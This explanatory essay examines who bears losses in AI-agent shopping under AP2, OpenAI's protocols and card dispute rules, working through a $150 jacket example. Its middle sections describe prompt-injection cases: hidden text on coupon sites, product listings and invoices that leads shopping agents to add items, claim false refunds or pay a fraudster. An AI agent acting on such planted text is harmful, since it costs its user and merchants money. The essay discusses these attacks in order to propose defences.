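None of the signatures shows that a later refund claim is true. In UCP's *Order Capability*, a refund is an entry that the shop adds to its own record of the order, perhaps with a note such as "Defective item", which the customer doesn't sign. The standard includes a permission for agents to handle cancellations and returns, but the only operation it lists is looking up an order, and it sends customers to the shop's own site for the rest. A claim that the jacket arrived torn therefore reaches the shop much as it did before, and the shop still needs retailers'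 existing checks on damage claims.

Having the customer sign refund claims on the trusted screen too would be useful. Like a text message asking her to confirm the claim, her signature would show whether she knew what her agent was telling the shop, but not whether the claim was true.

### OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard

OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol puts its limits in the payment token, a substitute for the card number. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI sets a maximum charge and an expiry time based on what the user selected in ChatGPT, and the shop's own payment processor issues the token. The protocol's *Delegate payment* page shows that the request for a token also names one shop and one checkout session, so a thief couldn't spend a stolen token at another shop.

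A payment token that allows up to $150 at a particular shop doesn't show which jacket the customer wanted. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* leaves refunds and chargebacks with the merchant and its payment processor.

OpenAI had used this approach for its Instant Checkout feature, but Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that it soon changed direction. On 13 November it launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, at first only for American subscribers to its Pro plan. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, total and card before each purchase, then approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the user authorised. The card network supplies a token that works in a shop's existing checkout.

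Asking the customer to approve every purchase is somewhat less convenient than having her set limits in advance, but it produces much clearer evidence. A customer who scanned her face to approve a screen reading "brown jacket, $150" would struggle to claim that she didn't expect the agent to buy it.

Visa's and Mastercard's schemes focus on identifying the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests so that a shop can tell it from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents their own payment tokens. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that both companies have released tools for managing the risks of agents and are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. This should help shops tell whether they are dealing with a person, the issue Amazon raised against Perplexity.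 It does less against refund fraud, because a dishonest customer can use an approved agent.

### Text planted for an agent to read

AP2's designers don't expect anyone to prevent prompt injection. The protocol's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every language model in the transaction as a potential attacker, including the customer's own agent. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which applies prompt injection to AP2 agents, warns that these attacks can bias the agents' choice of product or make them disclose another user's data.

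Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes two ways this could lead to retail fraud. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, constructed both hypothetical scenarios with help from language models.

In one scenario, hidden text on a coupon site causes a shopping agent to add a $100 gift card for the attacker to the user's basket. If the approval screen shows only a total, the user may mistake the extra $100 for taxes and fees. The remedy is for a trusted approval screen to list every item in the shop's signed order, regardless of how the agent describes it. If the user isn't present to approve the purchase, a $160 spending limit would block a $250 basket, but a $300 limit wouldn't unless she had also restricted what the agent could buy.

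In the other, hidden text in a product listing leads an agent to request a refund without sending anything back. This would work only if the shop's server paid without proof of a return. A server that waits for a courier's scan, or preferably for the item itself, would refuse the request. A fraudster could send the same request directly to a server with no such check, so the hidden text matters less than it seems. Unit 42 imagines criminals filing 10,000 false returns in an hour. At $150 each, that would be $1.5 million, so a shop should also cap the total it refunds automatically in an hour.

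AP2 is vulnerable when an agent buys within limits set in advance. A manipulated agent might use the same $160 authorisation at five shops and spend up to $800. The rules forbid this, but a manipulated agent may not obey them. Payment companies can prevent it by rejecting the second order, but AP2 only permits them to do so. Requiring the rejection would be safer and would match OpenAI's tokens, which work only once.

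### When the agent exceeds its instructions

A customer who disputes a card payment has to file the complaint under one of the card networks' categories. The long-standing categories don't suit a complaint that an agent bought the wrong thing.

She could say that the payment was unauthorised. American federal law defines unauthorised use of a credit card as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, from which the cardholder gets no benefit. The cardholder owes at most $50 for such use. But she gave the agent access to her card, and a security executive quoted in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* says that banks therefore regard the purchase as her responsibility. Mastercard also accepts that such a payment may be "technically authorized".

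The "not as described" category doesn't fit either, because it compares the goods with the shop's description. If a customer asked her agent for a black jacket and it ordered a brown one, the shop met its description by sending a brown jacket. She also can't honestly claim that nothing arrived. A dishonest customer can make whichever claim is hardest for the shop to disprove.

Kiplinger reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. For customers with other cards, the shop's ordinary returns policy is probably the best remedy.

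The bank may also lack the evidence to decide. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. This is partly by design in AP2, which protects privacy by sending the payment mandate to the payment companies and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shared fingerprint allows the two to be matched later. The shop should therefore keep its mandate, its receipt and the courier's proof of delivery for as long as a customer can dispute the payment.

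AP2 is meant to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish liability. It does not decide who is liable, and its rules don't cover how networks should use the mandates in a dispute. GLEIF (2026), which runs a global system for identifying companies, thinks existing law can allocate responsibility and that what is missing in practice is proof of what a user delegated. That seems right for many disputes. But Stone (2026) points out in *ADRP*, an individual proposal for an internet standard, that a valid cryptographic record of what an agent did doesn't show that it did what the user wanted.

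### A $150 jacket, with an honest complaint and a false one

Suppose the agent buys a brown jacket for $150. The jacket cost the shop $90, postage cost $10, and the shop's payment processor charges $20 for any chargeback, whoever wins. (These figures are invented.)

In the honest version, the customer had asked for black. If her signed limits specified black, the shop accepted an order it should have rejected. Its best option would be to take the jacket back. After paying another $10 for return postage, it will be $20 worse off than if she had never ordered. If it refuses, loses the chargeback and never gets the jacket back, it will be $120 worse off.

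If she mentioned the colour only in her chat with the agent, the signed record shows a valid order. Her complaint is still true, but her best evidence is the chat, which the shop has never seen. Her claim is against the agent's developer, and few people would pursue it over $150. The shop could refuse the return, win the dispute and keep $30 of its $50 profit. Accepting the return would leave it $50 worse off than that, which is worthwhile if keeping her as a customer is worth more than $50.

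In the false version, she saw the brown jacket on the trusted screen and approved it. She wears it for a month, then tells her bank that her AI bought it without permission. She tells this lie herself to get $150, so the usual question of who knew what the agent wrote doesn't arise. The checkout mandate shows that she approved the purchase, and the courier's record shows that the jacket reached her address. If the shop sends both in time, it should win the dispute.

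| Her complaint | What the records show | Who probably bears the $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, and her signed limits said "black" | The shop accepted an order outside her limits | The shop, which should get the jacket back |
| Honest, but she told only the agent "black" | A valid order | The customer, unless the shop accepts a return or her card covers agents' mistakes |
| False, after approving the brown jacket on the trusted screen | Her approval and the delivery | The customer |
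| False, after the agent used an ordinary web checkout | A payment and a delivery, but no approval | Usually the shop |

In the last row, the cardholder's bank usually bears the loss if it verified her identity at checkout, for example through its app. Otherwise, card rules tend to favour the cardholder when she denies an online purchase. IXOPAY, which sells payment software, says that banks don't yet have enough confidence in agents' purchases to share the risk, so merchants bear it by default. IXOPAY has a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits how card disputes already work.

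PayPal's rules are more favourable to sellers in that situation. Its Seller Protection can cover a payment that the customer calls unauthorised if the transaction was eligible, the seller can prove delivery to the listed address, and the seller answers PayPal's questions on time. PayPal doesn't ask whether an AI placed the order. If the jacket seller meets these conditions, it keeps the $150 even without a mandate. The protection doesn't cover complaints that an item differs from its description, so a customer who claims the jacket was torn can still leave the seller with the loss.

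If fighting a false dispute takes $15 of an employee's time, it is worthwhile for the $150 jacket whenever the shop has more than a one-in-ten chance of keeping the money, but never for a $12 order. PayPal warns that some automated systems may file chargebacks by themselves, including false claims that goods never arrived. Software that automatically sends the mandate and the delivery record would make small disputes worth contesting too.

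### When a fraudster deceives the agent

In the jacket example, the shop could lose money because of the customer's lie. An agent can also lose its own user's money. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026, considers a small business whose agent pays routine invoices of less than £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent transfers the money to the fraudster.

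The business could try to recover its money under two British rules, but neither clearly applies. Banks must refund unauthorised payments, but a customer can consent to payments in advance, and the business gave its agent permission to pay invoices. Since October 2024, banks must also reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which someone tricks a customer into sending a transfer. But the definition refers to manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", and here the fraudster manipulated software.

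The second obstacle shouldn't be hard to remove. In the Renault case, the court treated a lie told to a company's computer as a lie told to the company. Regulators could likewise treat a fraud on a customer's agent as a fraud on the customer. But covering every such loss would leave users with less reason to limit what their agents can do. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details from wider discretion over whom to pay. An agent restricted to verified details would have stopped at this invoice and asked the owner.

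A fraudster can also set up a fake shop. RUSI reports that in June ChatGPT was recommending websites that imitated Russell & Bromley, a shoe brand whose own site had closed. A signed order alone would not expose such a site, because a fake shop can publish its own key and sign its own prices. A customer who paid by card would have better protection, because she could dispute the charge when no shoes arrived.

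On 22 September, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned that agents might steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections, or ask for card details and type them directly into websites. The banks said the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), which carried Reuters' account of their report. They also reported that customers were unsure whether they would be protected or whom to approach if something went wrong.

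Banks are right to warn about the risks of alternatives to card payments, although they also benefit from doing so because they earn card fees. An agent told to minimise the price may accept a 3 per cent discount for a bank transfer without considering that its user gives up her chargeback rights. She would save $4.50 on the $150 jacket, but this is a bad bargain if more than 3 per cent of such sellers fail to deliver and she can't otherwise recover the money.

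The banks plan to discuss proposals with policymakers, including disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction and more transparency about how agents make decisions. They did not settle who should pay. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are also trying to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts, and that lawyers expect litigation over how far consumer-protection law covers agents' transactions.

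### Honest agents that look like fraud

Shops that tighten their defences may turn away honest agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that websites need to avoid blocking agents by accident, and that payment and risk systems need to recognise legitimate purchases. PayPal's fraud tools check for rapid purchases and signs of non-human behaviour, which an honest agent may show every time it shops. PayPal says that signals such as rapid-fire orders don't always indicate fraud.

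The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk managers at British online retailers. Most were preparing for agents as customers, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

Blocking orders can lose a shop more money than it saves. The jacket shop earns $50 on an honest order and loses $120 on a fraudulent one that ends in a lost chargeback, so refusing a group of orders saves money only if more than about 29 per cent of them are fraudulent. If its filter flags 100 orders from agents and ten are fraudulent, refusing all 100 prevents $1,200 of losses but gives up $4,500 of profit.

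A valid signature from a known agent is a reason to let an order through, although it gives the shop little information about the customer. For other orders, the shop could text the account holder and ask her to confirm. If 80 of the 90 honest customers reply, the shop earns $4,000 from them. A thief who has taken over an account would also need the account holder's phone, and a customer who confirms an order can't easily blame her agent for it later.
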